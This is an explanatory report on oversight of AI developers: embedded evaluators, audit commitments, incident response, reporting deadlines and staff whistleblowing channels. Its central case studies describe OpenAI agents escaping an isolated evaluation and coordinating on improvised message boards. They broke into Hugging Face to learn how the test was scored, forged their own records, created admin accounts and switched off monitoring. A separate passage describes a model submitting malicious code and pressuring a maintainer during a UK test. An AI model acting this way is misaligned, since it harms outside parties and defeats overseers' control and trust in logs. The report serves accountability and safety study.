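Other industries already have permanent inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses may not process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

These cases show, as Charnock and colleagues argue, that companies can host inspectors without losing their secrets or halting their work. They are weaker evidence that a private evaluator at an AI laboratory would have the same effect. A nuclear inspector has a legal right to enter and works for an agency that can shut the plant, whereas an AI laboratory invites its evaluators and could stop inviting them.

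Even official inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

### Costs and independence

Hosting evaluators takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. The laboratory has to vet each person, issue a computer, decide what they may see, and sometimes escort them. Evaluators who attack live monitors may set off false alarms or interrupt real work. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and those who move into one laboratory are no longer available to test another company's model. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days on site to investigate an incident at OpenAI in summer 2026, but they needed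 six days and about $400,000 in computing credits.

Laboratories also worry about leaks and lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer might fear having to hand over an evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They point out that an evaluator bound by a strict waiting period could be less of a risk than an employee who can change companies freely.

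The risk to independence is harder to manage. Evaluators who share an office with a team for two years may come to like its members, accept its assumptions or hope for a job there. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar rules, disclosure of conflicts of interest, staff rotation, and regular review by colleagues who work outside the laboratory. The drawback of rotation is that each newcomer has to learn the systems.

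External evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they audit. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is cited by Brundage and colleagues as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. The same risk applies to frontier AI, where there are only a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, new ways of paying for audits, and a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Evaluators who take no fee still need the company's permission for access.

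Control over publication is therefore a useful test of independence. In METR's summer investigation, OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, including much that was not sensitive. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered detailed questions about their internal use of AI. It could publish without the companies' approval, although it removed some supporting context without marking every omission. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer correct errors and remove sensitive details, but not hide a finding because it is embarrassing. They also consider a clause that would let the developer block publication. More companies might take part under such a clause, but readers would not see the worst results.

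### What the companies have promised

The promises differ in what the outsider may examine and in who can enforce them.

| Promise or rule | What the outsider does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's procedural review | Checks, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its policy's main procedures | Does not judge whether its decisions were sound |
| Anthropic's review of Risk Reports | Publishes a critique after reading the report with few or no redactions | Compulsory only in certain circumstances, chiefly for highly capable models |
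| EU Code of Practice | Tests the model, with twenty business days given as enough time for most evaluations | The company can skip it for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator |
| White House accord | Assesses whether the company's internal controls work | Voluntary |
| Offers by Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Works inside the company with access like an employee's | Voluntary; Anthropic alone promised ongoing access |
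| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits each year whether a large developer complies with the law's requirements | Depends on how good those requirements are |

When Anthropic introduced the review of Risk Reports in February 2026, it said that its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running trials. Anthropic therefore largely judges for itself when this demanding commitment takes effect.

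The EU Code's twenty business days is slightly longer than the three weeks METR had at Anthropic. That is reasonable for testing one model but too short for judging a company. The exception for similar models saves effort on minor updates, provided the models really are similar. Even a small update can change how a model behaves, as happened when GPT-4o became too flattering.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. According to Charnock and colleagues, he called this a unilateral commitment and proposed that Anthropic be allowed to redact sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised employee-like access.

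The White House accord followed on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signers. They agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to read the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way of enforcing it. On the day of the signing, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quoted him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text says it may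 make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has now agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a first board review by then. They have set no date for finishing an audit.

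The order is odd, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has any standards to be checked against. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets its own rules without anyone outside having agreed that they are strict enough. The auditor could still be useful if the contract also allows criticism of the standards.

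Outsiders have so far done much less auditing than the companies have now promised. Besides METR's early review of the sabotage report and its questionnaire to four companies, Charnock and colleagues describe only two cases of work inside laboratories, the three-week pilot at Anthropic and the six-day investigation at OpenAI. Both produced real findings, but neither was an ongoing check. The accord's first deadline has not yet passed.

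### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use AI hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects each sex and ethnic group, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.70, which would fail that rule. However, the city law sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish this ratio and go on using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

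Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. The employers without audits did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools. Others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law's definition, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers make that decision privately, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether a company is exempt or ignoring the law.

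The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools did not reach the right place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

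These figures measure compliance, not whether the audits that employers did carry out made hiring fairer. They do suggest that a legal duty achieves little if each company decides whether it is covered and the regulator waits for complaints. Enforcement should be easier for frontier AI in one respect, because SB 315 will cover only a handful of large developers, and Illinois officials can list them and ask each one for its audit.

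## Responsibility and response when something goes wrong

When an evaluation, alarm or audit shows that a system is faulty, someone has to act, often at night and with incomplete information. Companies respond faster if they have decided beforehand who may take which actions.

### Decisions to settle in advance

Before launch, the furniture retailer could write its answers on a single page.

| Question | The retailer's answer |
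|---|---|
| Who owns the assistant? | The head of customer service, by name, with a named deputy |
| Who may switch it off? | Any engineer on call, at any hour, without asking |
| Who may switch it back on? | The owner, after a retest, with the agreement of someone outside her team |
| Who accepts the risk that remains? | The finance director for losses up to €50,000 a year; the chief executive for anything that could injure a customer |

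The owner is the person who must answer for the assistant's failures, whoever built it. If the retailer gave the job jointly to customer service and the software team, each might assume the other was dealing with a problem.

Switching the assistant off should be easier than switching it on. Suppose that an evening without automatic refunds costs €300 in extra staff time, and that a serious fault left running overnight costs €6,000. Switching the assistant off is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 5 per cent. If engineers had to be sure of the fault, or had to wake a director first, they would switch it off far too rarely.

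No correction removes all risk, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That person needs enough authority to refuse, and shouldn't be responsible for meeting the launch date. The retailer also keeps a written record of each decision, with the date, the evidence, any objections and the events that would reopen it. Without such a record, people who approved a launch may later believe they had doubts at the time, even if they didn't.

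### Who decides at the leading laboratories

The largest AI developers have formal bodies for these decisions. The Google DeepMind entry in the table comes from the February 2025 version of the company's safety framework.

| Company | Who decides | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
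| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, which approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold | One of those councils, the AGI Safety Council, which periodically reviews how the company applies the framework |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out Anthropic's safety framework. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, and decides what the framework means where its wording is unclear. The officer and the chief executive also judge whether each Risk Report is adequate. They then send the report, their decisions, and colleagues' comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors.

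The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. Their approval is required, however, when Anthropic relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, namely that its models add little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. This exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure could use that argument to justify almost anything. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

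OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of safety leaders from several departments. OpenAI says the group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, while the board committee provides independent oversight. At both companies, executives make the final decision in ordinary cases.

These arrangements mainly concern releases and safety policy, so they are less useful to an engineer who notices something odd during a late-night test. OpenAI discovered this in the summer of 2026 and has since promised to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify the people affected and approve a restart.

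### One incident from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a cot because its side can come loose. Eleven days later, a father reports to the retailer that its AI assistant has just told him the cot is safe for his newborn.

| Step | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Detection | The employee who reads the complaint recognises it as a safety incident and calls the engineer on duty |
| Containment | The engineer stops the assistant from answering questions about cots and sends them to trained staff |
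| Preserving evidence | She copies the conversations, the catalogue and the version records to separate storage, and suspends the routine deletion of old conversations |
| Notification | The retailer warns every customer who received the advice, and tells the manufacturer and the product safety authority |
| Root cause analysis | A small team, led by someone who didn't build the assistant, works out why this could happen |
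| Correction | Named people repair the causes by set dates |
| Retest | The team puts an invented recall into a test copy and checks that the assistant warns customers about it |
| Publication | The retailer publishes what happened, whom it affected and what has changed |

The steps overlap in practice. The retailer should warn parents the same day, before it knows the cause. Containment can also destroy evidence, because restarting a server may erase what was in its memory, so the engineer needs to know in advance what to copy first.

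A company can publish a short notice first and add more as the facts become clearer. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach praises Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, for handling its own break-in this way. Its first notice, on 16 July 2026, gave only what it knew and said it was still assessing the effects on customers. A detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July, and on 30 July a correction about which outside organisations were involved.

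### Looking for the root cause

The retailer's team finds that the assistant was reading a catalogue from before the recall. If the team only updates the catalogue, the next recall might go wrong in the same way. A root cause analysis continues until it reaches causes whose removal would prevent other failures too.

1. The catalogue was old because the nightly update had failed for two weeks.
2. Nobody noticed because the error messages went to an employee who had left in January.
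3. They still went to him because the retailer has no list of the automatic messages each employee receives.
4. The nightly test messages missed the problem because none of them concerned a recalled product.

The third and fourth causes are independent, and a team that followed a single chain of "why" questions might find only one of them. The analysis could also continue indefinitely, to the retailer's budget and then to competition among furniture shops. A practical place to stop is the deepest cause the company can change.

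Some explanations sound convincing but are wrong, so the team should try to reproduce the failure. If a test copy with the old catalogue recommends the cot and one with the current catalogue does not, the first cause is well established. A language model's answers vary, so the team has to repeat the question many times.

"Human error" is seldom a good final explanation for a failure. An engineer may well have overlooked a message, and the retailer can't ensure that this never happens again, but it can send such messages to two people and raise an alarm if neither responds.

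### How soon a developer must tell the authorities

The retailer's incident falls under ordinary product safety law. A developer of frontier models has further deadlines, which Kodama and Chen summarise as follows.

| Rules | What has happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from loss of control over a model, or from unauthorised access to its weights; a catastrophic risk that has become real; a model that deceptively gets round its developer's controls | 15 days |
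| California | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
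| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident under the RAISE Act | 72 hours |

In California, ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while 24-hour warnings go to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. Deceptive behaviour does not have to be reported if it occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out, since laboratories would otherwise have to report tests that worked as intended.

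The European deadlines apply to the initial report. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and must deliver a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events and the corrections. The developer keeps the documents for at least five years.

The rules differ on when a laboratory must report stolen model weights. In a hypothetical case, a large American laboratory discovers on 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of a model it sells in Europe and New York, but nobody has been hurt. The EU Code requires the laboratory to report the theft by 6 March. California does not require a report, because its law covers stolen weights only once they have led to death or injury. New York's law is very similar to California's in other respects, so the same is probably true there.

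On 12 May the laboratory learns that criminals have used the stolen model to shut down a European hospital's computers, and that a patient has died.

| Deadline | Report |
|---|---|
| 13 May | California's 24-hour warning, if more deaths are imminent |
| 14 May | EU report on the disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 15 May | New York |
| 22 May | EU report on the death |
| 27 May | California's ordinary report |

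California could therefore learn of the theft 87 days after the laboratory discovered it. The 24-hour rule might not make the report arrive any sooner, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and the theft did not become one until somebody was hurt. This limit spares California many reports about harmless intrusions, but stolen weights are most dangerous in the weeks when nobody knows who has them. A laboratory can still warn the state voluntarily.

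All these deadlines start when the developer discovers something, but that moment is hard to date in a large company because one team may see a warning sign weeks before anyone with authority understands it. OpenAI had this problem in 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, most of them meant to work alone and without internet access. Many of the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below.

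| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to similar behaviour in an evaluation, and the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation, takes the affected service offline and removes the agents' access |
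| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the break-in |

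OpenAI told the public one day after it made the connection, which is fast, but almost eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw agents doing what they later did on a larger scale. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The decision of 27 June is the clearest failure of responsibility. Responders had correctly identified an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, and someone advised letting the evaluation run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. It says that when the outage came a week later, the leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They closed the route the agents had used but had no reason to ask whether agents would look for another,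 and by early on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Containment was also slow to finish. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the main family of research models involved, but six days later it found one more version still running. To stop every copy of a model quickly, a company needs a list of where each one runs and who owns it.

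### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes of the incident. The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, and they adopted goals from one another. Training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

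Other causes lay in how OpenAI ran the test. It had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident.

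OpenAI also acknowledges weaknesses in how its staff passed on early warnings. On 27 June, an evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are instead expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation when nobody answers the alert.

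OpenAI paused part of its training of new models and moved staff to safety work. It has given a detailed and often unflattering account of the technical causes but much less detail about the human decisions, which it says it is still reviewing.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could see in six days on site.

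| They had | They did not have |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions | Access to the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away |
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's own report before it came out |
| Seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why | Permission to judge the safeguards, OpenAI's response or its planned corrections |

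Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The researchers said the agreed period began on 26 June, although almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions limited the review more than the dates did. The decision of 27 June fell within the period, but OpenAI's handling of it was outside the agreed scope, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how it happened.

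Within those limits, the investigation explained the attack better than early accounts, which described a theft of test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Hiding the answer files better would therefore not have addressed the agents' main motive.

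The belief also led agents to look for ways of falsifying their own records. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries. The ones the researchers found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but the researchers could not rule out better forgeries. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained the power to alter it. Investigators of AI incidents can no longer assume that the logs are intact. Developers need to store them where the models under test can't write to them.

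Because there was so much material, the researchers left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and interpreting the material too charitably. The researchers did not catch the agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US air crash investigators have. That is a fair long-term aim. Those investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, and they choose their own questions.

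### What came out later

OpenAI gave its first public talk about the break-in on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, where staff traced the origins to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Its technical report, published three weeks later, led to headlines about the missed warnings, such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

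It then emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki, which OpenAI disclosed only after independent researchers had found it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that the company had reportedly known for months. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by critics of OpenAI, says it had known for weeks. The piece also lists incidents involving an Australian government health website and US government agency websites. Around the end of September, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

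Some of the delay was innocent, because OpenAI had to search millions of records for behaviour it hadn't looked for before, and such a search turns up old incidents long after they happened. This doesn't excuse the delay over the wiki, which OpenAI apparently already knew about. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked", and Nolan reports that the company accepts that it needs clearer standards. In the same week as the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies punishing them for raising concerns.

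The reporting laws fit this case poorly. The closest match is California's category for a model that deceptively gets round its developer's controls. If OpenAI discovered such an incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. If it discovered one in late May, the report was due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. It is debatable whether either event met the legal definition. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a model that was for internal use only. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules may not cover that model.

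### California's lawsuit

State officials have relied on broader law. Several attorneys general jointly demanded information from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General describes in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly says that OpenAI released the experimental model, which the company only tested internally. California issued a subpoena, and on 16 November it sued.

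California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices. The state argues that the hack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

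OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published. Even if both points are true, they do not settle the case. If the danger is common in the industry, that supports the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen it. The warnings of May and June support that claim more directly, although warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight.

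Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Other laboratories will have noticed that a candid report can be cited in a lawsuit.

### The British testing incident

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 also submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were switched off.

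The institute ran the test and Anthropic had built the model, so they shared responsibility, and each published a review in October. For the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, researchers replayed the situation with variations and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* judged the model's conduct more directly, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty".

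The institute's experiment is more useful for finding a cause, because it tested an obvious explanation, that the model would have stopped if it had known the target was real. Anthropic's judgement is notable because a company has good reason to describe its own product's behaviour more mildly. Neither review was independent. A model's dishonesty also can't fully explain an incident in which people had left a route to the internet open.

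Even so, two separate reviews by organisations with different interests are better than one. In the OpenAI case, one company was responsible for the model, the test and the containment, and the victim was the only other party with extensive records of its own.

In both incidents, agents improvised message boards. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's incident report when they note that other companies' agents have done this too. If laboratories had shared such cases in the spring, OpenAI's on-call staff might have recognised the message board they saw in June.

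### Reviews that blame no one

Investigators depend on people who know what went wrong, and those people will say less if they could lose their jobs for telling the truth. Many software companies therefore hold blameless reviews after a failure. The participants assume that everyone acted reasonably on what they knew at the time, and ask why the action seemed right. At the retailer, an engineer who admits having ignored an error message can explain that she gets 200 of them a day. If she expected punishment, she might say that the message never arrived, and the team would spend a week looking for a fault in the mail system.

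Aviation has built this principle into its institutions. Besides NASA's confidential reporting system, the United States has the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't fine anyone. American law bars anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, and the aviation regulator can still impose penalties, but both have to rely on other evidence.

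AI has no such protection, and this affects even outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how much blunter the report would have been if companies had to admit investigators.

Critics object that a review that blames no one leaves nobody answerable. "The process failed" is a convenient finding for the executives who designed the process, set the launch date and refused to pay for more staff. It can also seem insulting to the people harmed. The objection is strongest when a company reviews itself, because the company decides both whether anyone was to blame and what the public learns.

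Separating punishment from other kinds of responsibility can answer most of the objection. The owner of a system can be required to explain the failure, fix it by a set date and pay compensation, even if no individual deserves punishment. A court can likewise hold a company liable without blaming the engineer on duty.

Aviation and medicine use what they call a just culture to deal with cases in which somebody does deserve punishment. European aviation law protects people who report honest mistakes, but not those guilty of gross negligence or deliberate violations. Many American hospitals use three categories associated with the engineer and lawyer David Marx.

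| Conduct | Example at the retailer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An engineer loads last month's catalogue by mistake | Support her, and make the mistake harder to repeat |
| Risky shortcut | A team skips the retest on Fridays, as everyone there does | Coach the team, and remove its reason for hurrying |
| Recklessness | A manager learns that the assistant is recommending a recalled cot, and leaves it on to protect weekend sales | Discipline |

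Investigators often apply a substitution test, asking whether other people with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If they would, replacing the person will change little. The result of a mistake should not affect how investigators categorize it. A shortcut that kills someone is no more reckless than the same shortcut when it harms no one, though people find this hard to accept.

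The line can be difficult to draw even with these tools. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. She reported her mistake at once. But she had also missed several warnings and overridden a safeguard on the medicine cabinet, which she said nurses at the hospital did routinely. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Many nurses saw the override as an ordinary shortcut, and nursing organisations warned that the conviction would make others afraid to report errors.

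Based on what OpenAI has published, the advice given on 27 June looks more like an error than recklessness. The staff on call had no clear rule for when to stop an evaluation, and nobody had seen agents carry out an attack like the one that followed. Other trained responders might well have given the same advice. Under the new 30-minute rule, however, someone who receives a severe alert, can't explain it and lets the evaluation run would be ignoring an explicit instruction.

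It is harder to judge the people who decided how much to monitor the evaluations and who would be told about warnings. Bonta's word "knowingly" amounts to accusing them of recklessness. A blameless review among engineers can't settle whether that accusation is true, and neither could the outside researchers, because their terms excluded the question.

A company can keep these matters apart by running two processes. At the retailer, the review team looks for causes and promises that nobody will be punished for an honest account. If it finds signs of recklessness, such as the manager's decision to leave the assistant on, it passes that matter to a separate investigator, who gathers evidence from scratch and reports to the directors. Neither the manager nor anyone else involved in the decision should choose the investigator.

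## How a company handles a concern raised by staff

Most concerns need no formal route. For example, an engineer asks why a test is missing, and a colleague runs it. Staff need an internal channel, which is a set route for reporting a concern with someone obliged to respond, when an informal conversation fails or when the person who would normally fix the problem also caused it. If a manager has been reckless, an investigator can look into it only if somebody reports it.

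### The parts of a channel

| Part | What the company decides | What a bad choice leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether contractors, former staff and outside testers may report | Some of the people who saw the problem have no way in |
| Scope | Which concerns count | The company can turn a report away without looking into it |
| Entry | Who receives a report | The only recipient is the person whom the report accuses |
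| Sorting | Who decides what kind of case it is | Someone treats a broken rule as a difference of opinion |
| Investigation | Who gathers the facts, and with what access | The investigator can't tell a good technical answer from a bad one |
| Feedback | What the reporter learns, and when | She hears nothing and assumes that nothing happened |
| Oversight | Which reports reach the board | Executives can overlook a series of similar reports |

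A channel that covered only breaches of the law wouldn't help the furniture retailer's tester, whose manager removed the messages about a death in the family, because no law specifies which messages the retailer must test. A channel for any staff concern would cover her report, but it would also receive unrelated complaints, such as those about the car park, so someone would have to sort the reports. That person shouldn't work for the manager and should know enough about testing to see why the missing messages matter.

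Many companies have their lawyers handle concerns raised by staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier policy because the legal team that ran the reporting channels would also have to defend the company. Lawyers are good at gathering evidence, so it makes sense for them to advise an investigator, but they are a poor choice to decide whether to open a case that could embarrass their employer.

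### Anonymous reports that allow a reply

An unsigned letter protects the employee who wrote it, but the company can't ask them what they meant. Two-way anonymous systems let both sides exchange messages through a shared mailbox, usually on a website that an outside firm runs.

1. The reporter describes the problem on the website without giving her name.
2. The website gives her a case number and a password.
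3. An investigator reads the report and leaves a question, such as which version of the model she means.
4. The reporter logs in a few days later, answers, and perhaps adds a document.
5. The investigator leaves the result in the same place.

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, a system for reporting concerns, in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). The company says it has no access to the technical data that could identify an anonymous reporter. Anthropic uses a system from NAVEX, which sells reporting software.

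Anonymous reporting software hides where a message came from, but the content can identify its author. Suppose six people know that a team skipped an evaluation, and two of them approved the decision. An anonymous report has four likely authors, and a follow-up question that only one of them could answer would identify her. A careful investigator avoids this by requesting the test records for the last ten releases, so that nobody can tell which release prompted the request.

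The system also fails if the reporter never logs in again, because the company can't reach her and so can't clarify a report that was too vague.

### A skipped evaluation at OpenAI

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an engineer at a leading laboratory notices that a model due for release on 15 March has no result for a cyberattack evaluation. She believes the company's safety framework requires this evaluation. Her manager tells her not to worry, but she decides to report the missing result.

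At OpenAI, her report would fall under the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to the company. It has one route for misconduct and another for AI safety concerns, and her report fits both. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its rules on testing AI as misconduct, and lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its safety framework, as an example of an AI safety concern.

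| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did someone break a law or a company policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| First reply | Within 2 business days, as a target | No deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with experts on the subject |
| Method | Documents and interviews | A review that is expressly not a formal investigation |
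| Later contact | An update within 30 days, except in special circumstances, and news of the outcome | Notice that the review has ended |
| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

On the misconduct route, the engineer should get a reply by 3 March and an update by 31 March. An investigator would collect the test records and interview the people who approved the release. On the safety route, the Compliance team could find that the people in charge of the release knew about the gap and had consulted the right colleagues. It could then close the review without establishing who skipped the evaluation or whether the framework allowed it.

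The choice between the routes depends largely on intent, which the engineer can't determine from a missing test result. She would do best to describe what she knows, say that it may be misconduct, and ask which route the company has chosen. She can also argue that skipping a required evaluation may be misconduct even if it was an accident. OpenAI counts violations of the law as misconduct, and applies the word "intentional" only to violations of its own policies. Skipping the evaluation may have been illegal, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

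OpenAI has a reasonable case for a separate route for safety concerns. It explains that these concerns often take a lot of context to evaluate and that people can disagree about them in good faith. If an engineer thinks a filter is too weak and her colleagues disagree, a misconduct investigation would be unfair to them and would make everyone more guarded. But an investigator can usually tell from dated records whether a required evaluation took place. OpenAI could sort reports better by first asking whether an investigator can check the claim against records, and considering intent later.

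In OpenAI's misconduct route, the investigator gathers the facts and then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager", but OpenAI does not explain who that is when the report accuses a senior executive.

Neither route automatically delays the launch. The 30-day update could arrive 16 days after the model's release. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule applies to severe automatic alerts, but an engineer's written warning has no comparable effect.

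### The same report at Anthropic

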